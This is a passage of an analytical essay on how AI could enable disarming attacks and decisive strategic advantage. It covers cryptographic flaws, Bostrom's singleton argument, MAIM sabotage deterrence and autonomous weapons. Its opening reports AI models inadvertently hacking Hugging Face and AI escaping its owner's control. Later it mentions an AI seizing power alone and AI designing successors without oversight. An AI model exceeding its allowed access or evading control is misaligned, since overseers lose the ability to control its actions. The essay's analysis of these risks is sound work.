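AI systems that are skilled at hacking can also escape their owner's control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. A state that relied on such systems for sabotage might hit targets it had not chosen, which would make it harder to limit the scale of an operation.

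None of this shows that AI could switch off a major power's nuclear forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that hacking may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, since bombs cannot reach a command bunker 700 metres underground but its networks might be open to attack. But they add that an attacker cannot test its malware on the real system beforehand. Weisiger argues that AI has no reliable way into systems with no outside connection. Stuxnet did get into the isolated plant at Natanz, so isolation is not perfect protection. Pimpale thinks an outright hack of missile-warning systems is unlikely, and expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them.

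### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also begun to find flaws in the mathematics that secures messages. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for proving who sent a message, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

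The findings announced on 5 December are more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the government and the companies tried to calm them.

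The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings. The secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak systems. The early notice also meant that the world's leading military power knew about flaws in widely used cryptography before its rivals did. If it could turn them into a working attack, it might read messages that other governments believed were secure and learn where their forces were or what their leaders intended. Nothing public shows that it has done so.

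Such an attack would kill nobody directly and put none of the attacker's people at risk. It would mainly make intelligence cheaper to gather, while every country that relies on the old methods would have to pay to replace them. Better intelligence could make a later military strike safer for the attacker, as hacked cameras did for Israel in Iran.

Any American head start may be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a laboratory in another country could probably do the same. The companies also pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. The companies plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Governments with older equipment may take longer, and changing the cryptography will not protect messages a rival has already recorded.

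## Would near-costless disarmament make states seek decisive advantage?

Nobody knows whether AI will make a disarming attack possible, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered what a state might do with that ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He asked whether a government with such a lead would use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He gave several reasons why it might hold back, and some of them weaken as disarmament becomes less destructive and more certain to succeed.

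### Reasons to leave an advantage unused

Most governments value what they have more than what they might gain. Bostrom remarks that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding it tenfold. Suppose a government thinks that ten times its territory would be only 25% better than its present territory, and that it would lose everything if the attempt failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. A more reliable method could therefore tempt even a cautious government, and one that did it little harm when it failed would tempt it at much lower odds.

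Governments also follow moral rules, settle for what is good enough, or act according to the role they think their country plays. A rule against killing civilians would not forbid a bloodless attack, but a rule against governing other nations without their consent still would.

Leaders may also doubt that victory would bring what they want, even if a more reliable weapon removed their doubts about the attack itself. Bostrom points out that successful revolutions often fail to produce the outcome their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before doing something irreversible and unprecedented.

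People who seize power together have to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could take control and shut out the other 40. But 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so all 100 have some reason to keep the existing rules. He notes that this fear would not restrain an AI system acting alone. It would also restrain a government less if machines did most of the work, because its leaders would depend on fewer people.

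The last reason is the death and damage the attack itself would cause. Bostrom thinks a state would find a first strike far more tempting if it could "safely disarm all other nations at the press of a button", killing nobody and damaging almost nothing.

He applies the same reasoning to the American nuclear monopoly. He thinks the United States may have had, or could have gained, a decisive military advantage between 1945 and 1949, but that conquering the world by nuclear war would still have had "almost unthinkably large" costs. American planners at the time also expected terrible costs, but they doubted they had such an advantage.

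Bostrom also describes a gentler option, in which Washington would have traded its nuclear monopoly for a strong world government. The Baruch Plan, a version of this, would have ended the great powers' vetoes on atomic matters. Stalin rejected it because he could see that other countries would outvote the Soviet Union. Rivals may see an offer to share power as a defeat if they expect to be in the minority.

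### The leader, the laggard and everyone else

In the bargaining model, a state that is certain to win at no cost can get the entire prize by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. A rival that knows this will concede everything, and nobody fights. Pimpale similarly expects a state that could disarm its nuclear rivals to have enormous leverage in negotiations, even if it never used the weapons.

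The danger of war is greater before the leader's advantage is complete, while the state that is behind (the laggard) can still do something about it. Under Powell's condition for preventive war, if the leader's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 95%, a very patient laggard does better by attacking now, provided that the war would destroy less than about 31% of the prize. A nuclear war would probably destroy much more, so sabotage is more attractive than open war. Suppose the laggard holds 50% of the prize now and expects to hold 5% once the leader finishes. Sabotage with a 40% chance of preserving the present balance would raise its expected share from 5% to 23%, so it gains by trying if it expects retaliation and other losses to take less than 18% of the prize.

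Pimpale thinks sabotage would have to come early, because by the time the leader's lead is large, it will already have trained very capable AI systems. The laggard could also build more weapons, but this would not work if the leader could counter them more cheaply. A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research, but Pimpale expects the leader to refuse a treaty that only helps the laggard.

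The leader could promise not to abuse its position, but the laggard would have little reason to believe it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union the missile defences he hoped to build. According to Bostrom, Mikhail Gorbachev thought this was a trick, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The offer failed, though Reagan may have been sincere.

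Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues that a lagging state might act on a mistaken belief about how far ahead the leader is (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable tasks. Even if AGI could never enable a disarming strike, a state could attack because it feared a rival would soon be able to launch one. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps concludes that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

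In his chapter on AGI in the same collection, Fearon says he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He expects a laggard to find new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as hiding them inside the leader's country. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, is a possible precedent. American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited it seem to have contributed to Poseidon's development. If other states respond this way, the leader may never gain the advantage it sought, but everyone will have more dangerous weapons.

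Other states have to decide whether to join the leader or unite against it. In the earlier example from Che and colleagues, a bystander helped the first victim if it thought its own chance of being attacked next was above 60%. If the leader's chance of beating the combined states rose from 20% to 60%, that threshold would reach 100%, and no bystander would help. Potential victims have more reason to unite when the leader can attack with few losses, but they stop uniting once its attacks are likely enough to succeed. So a coalition would have to form before the leader's weapons were ready.

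The size and length of a country's lead also matter. Bostrom found that, for six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, the second country to acquire each one was 1 to 60 months behind the first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. But a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the work of improving AI. A government that expected to lose its lead within a few months would also feel more pressure to use it.

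### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning the laggard's motive for sabotage into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The responses would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Their example of a red line was AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion.

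Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would consider sabotaging rivals' AI projects anyway, so it is better to agree in advance what would provoke sabotage. The largest projects need enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Hendrycks and Khoja see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that a state would alarm even its allies if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, because a system that nobody controlled would threaten those allies too.

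Critics doubt that governments could tell when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI progress is gradual, however, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot easily observe how far a rival has got. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that a model built to write software may also be good at AI research, so a red line would have to cover much ordinary development. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

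Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the country's power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since states may have other reasons not to attack the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

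It is also uncertain whether sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from its last saved version, and hardware spread over many sites is hard to destroy at once. MIRI's essay says that when American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects in strategy games, the sabotage slowed progress but did not end it. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. By December 2026, Iran still had enriched uranium after two American campaigns, so the comparison supported MAIM's critics as much as the proposal.

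Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage alone gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that keeps going still has a 20% chance of success. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which brings back the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage diverts money and talent from research, so the threat could slow a determined state even if it did not stop it.

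Better security for AI projects could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became very hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missile attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the project. Few companies would choose to leave themselves open to sabotage.

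Other proposals try to reduce the reward for being first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint. These measures would lower the leader's chance of imposing its will and so weaken its rival's reason to strike early. But they depend on defences keeping pace with unknown weapons.

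### Cheap force against weaker opponents

If nuclear weapons continue to protect the states that have them, a dominant power would mostly use AI against states without them. Fearon expects AGI to be little help in conquering North Korea, but thinks it could help an early user seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan do.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that weapons able to find and attack targets without human control will make war easier to start. They assume these weapons follow the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even so, fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die, so its leader would face less opposition at home to attacking a weak state. Between strong states, they expect more small clashes, any of which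 could escalate. The problem gets worse as the weapons improve, because better machines can replace more soldiers. They also think having fewer soldiers on the ground would make it harder for journalists and civilian officials to discover war crimes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on existing research and announced military programmes rather than new data. Kratos, an American manufacturer, has said it can build several hundred of its Valkyrie combat drones a year for $2–5 million each, far less than the price of a crewed fighter. Lower prices make the scenario more plausible, but they are not evidence that governments will start more wars. Like Gartzke, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker opponents to turn to terrorism and assassination, and they recommend keeping a significant number of soldiers on the battlefield.

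Small wars can also draw in great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the danger as the product of four factors: how many such wars there are, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often those wars start to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to stop them. They do not put numbers on the factors. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving a state were under way, the most since records began in 1946. As an illustration, if great powers backed opposite sides in 20% of them, 2% of these began to escalate each year, and diplomacy failed in 10% of those cases, the expected number of great-power wars would be about 0.024 a year, or one in 41 years. If cheap weapons increased both the number of conflicts and the share that draw in great powers by half, it would be one in 18 years.

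Kempkey and colleagues point out that no Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the superpowers, but they credit crisis management that sometimes barely worked. It relied on having hours to decide and on patrons being able to keep some distance from the forces they backed. They think faster, more autonomous weapons could reduce both the time and the distance. Small wars also let great powers test AI weapons in battle, which could speed up their arms race. Fighters carry their skills elsewhere, too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although reports of cartel members training in Ukraine came after that increase.

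Their conclusions cover the direction of these effects, not their size, and depend on weaker states and armed groups obtaining capable AI. They do not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war, so they cannot say how the two dangers compare. They consider their third argument, that small wars could lead people to deploy AI systems they cannot control, the most speculative.

### What a bloodless victory would still cost

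Even a state that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would have to deal with them afterwards. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects AI to make occupation harder in one respect, because people who suspected that the occupier's messages were AI propaganda might resist more strongly. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not settle everyday disputes. A leading state could keep its rivals disarmed without occupying them, but it would need to inspect them indefinitely and strike again whenever they rebuilt.

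Allies would also have reason to be afraid. A state that could disarm its enemies could probably disarm its friends, and would need their help less. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid the project from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally. Allies of a leading AI power might therefore demand a share in the technology, build their own, or look for another protector.

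Uncertainty would also remain. Fearon notes that hacking weakens confidence in every complex operation, since commanders cannot know whether an enemy has broken into their systems. If both sides had this problem, attacking would look riskier to each, but if the leader alone could find intruders, only the laggard would be restrained.

The leader would also need other people to accept its rule. Bostrom suggests that there might be no convincing moral objection to a permanent singleton if its founders meant to benefit everyone, for example through a fair and representative world government. Fearon is more sceptical, arguing that if AI really gave its owner almost unlimited power, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it. The founders' good intentions would not bind whoever came to control the system later.

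Finally, the people who build or operate the systems could refuse to take part. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 is an early test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel declaration under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's declaration by two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

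According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The supplier's power to refuse was therefore part of the case against it. The dispute shows that a company can create legal and political difficulties for a government that uses its systems without limits, but the government can penalise the company and may find another supplier. Refusal would matter most if only one or two companies could build the system, or if many engineers and officers refused together.

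### Domination or fewer deaths

Those who fear domination can argue that states have tolerated rivals they disliked largely because removing them would have been ruinous, though this is usually credited to restraint. If the leading state could disarm others with little loss, it could demand nearly everything, and no promise to stop would bind its future governments. Even a government with no wish to rule others might disarm its rivals, because its lead could disappear and the next leading state might be less kind. The disarmed states would then be unable to resist any later demand.

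This argument holds only if the leader knows the attack will work, rivals cannot restore their deterrent or sabotage the project in time, and the burdens of governing and refusal stay small. Leaders must also either want more power or fear losing what they have. Bush's refusal to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 suggests that these motives shouldn't be taken for granted.

The opposing case begins with the danger of leaving things as they are. A one in a thousand chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, for example, amounts to an average of 100,000 deaths a year. A disarming attack that ended this danger could, on average, save more lives than it took within a year, even if it killed the tens of thousands that Pimpale estimates for a precise nuclear strike. Governments could also stop spending money on arms races. A state strong enough to make resistance pointless might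 prevent smaller wars, since other states would have no reason to fight over an outcome they already knew.

The calculation depends heavily on the attack working. A 1% chance of it failing and setting off the war it was meant to prevent would mean a million expected deaths, as many as ten years of the original danger. The argument also assumes that the laggard does not strike first when it sees the attack coming, that disarmed states do not turn to terrorism or rebellion, and that the victor continues to use its power well. That last assumption is fragile. For example, one American president tightened the rules on drone strikes and a later one removed them.
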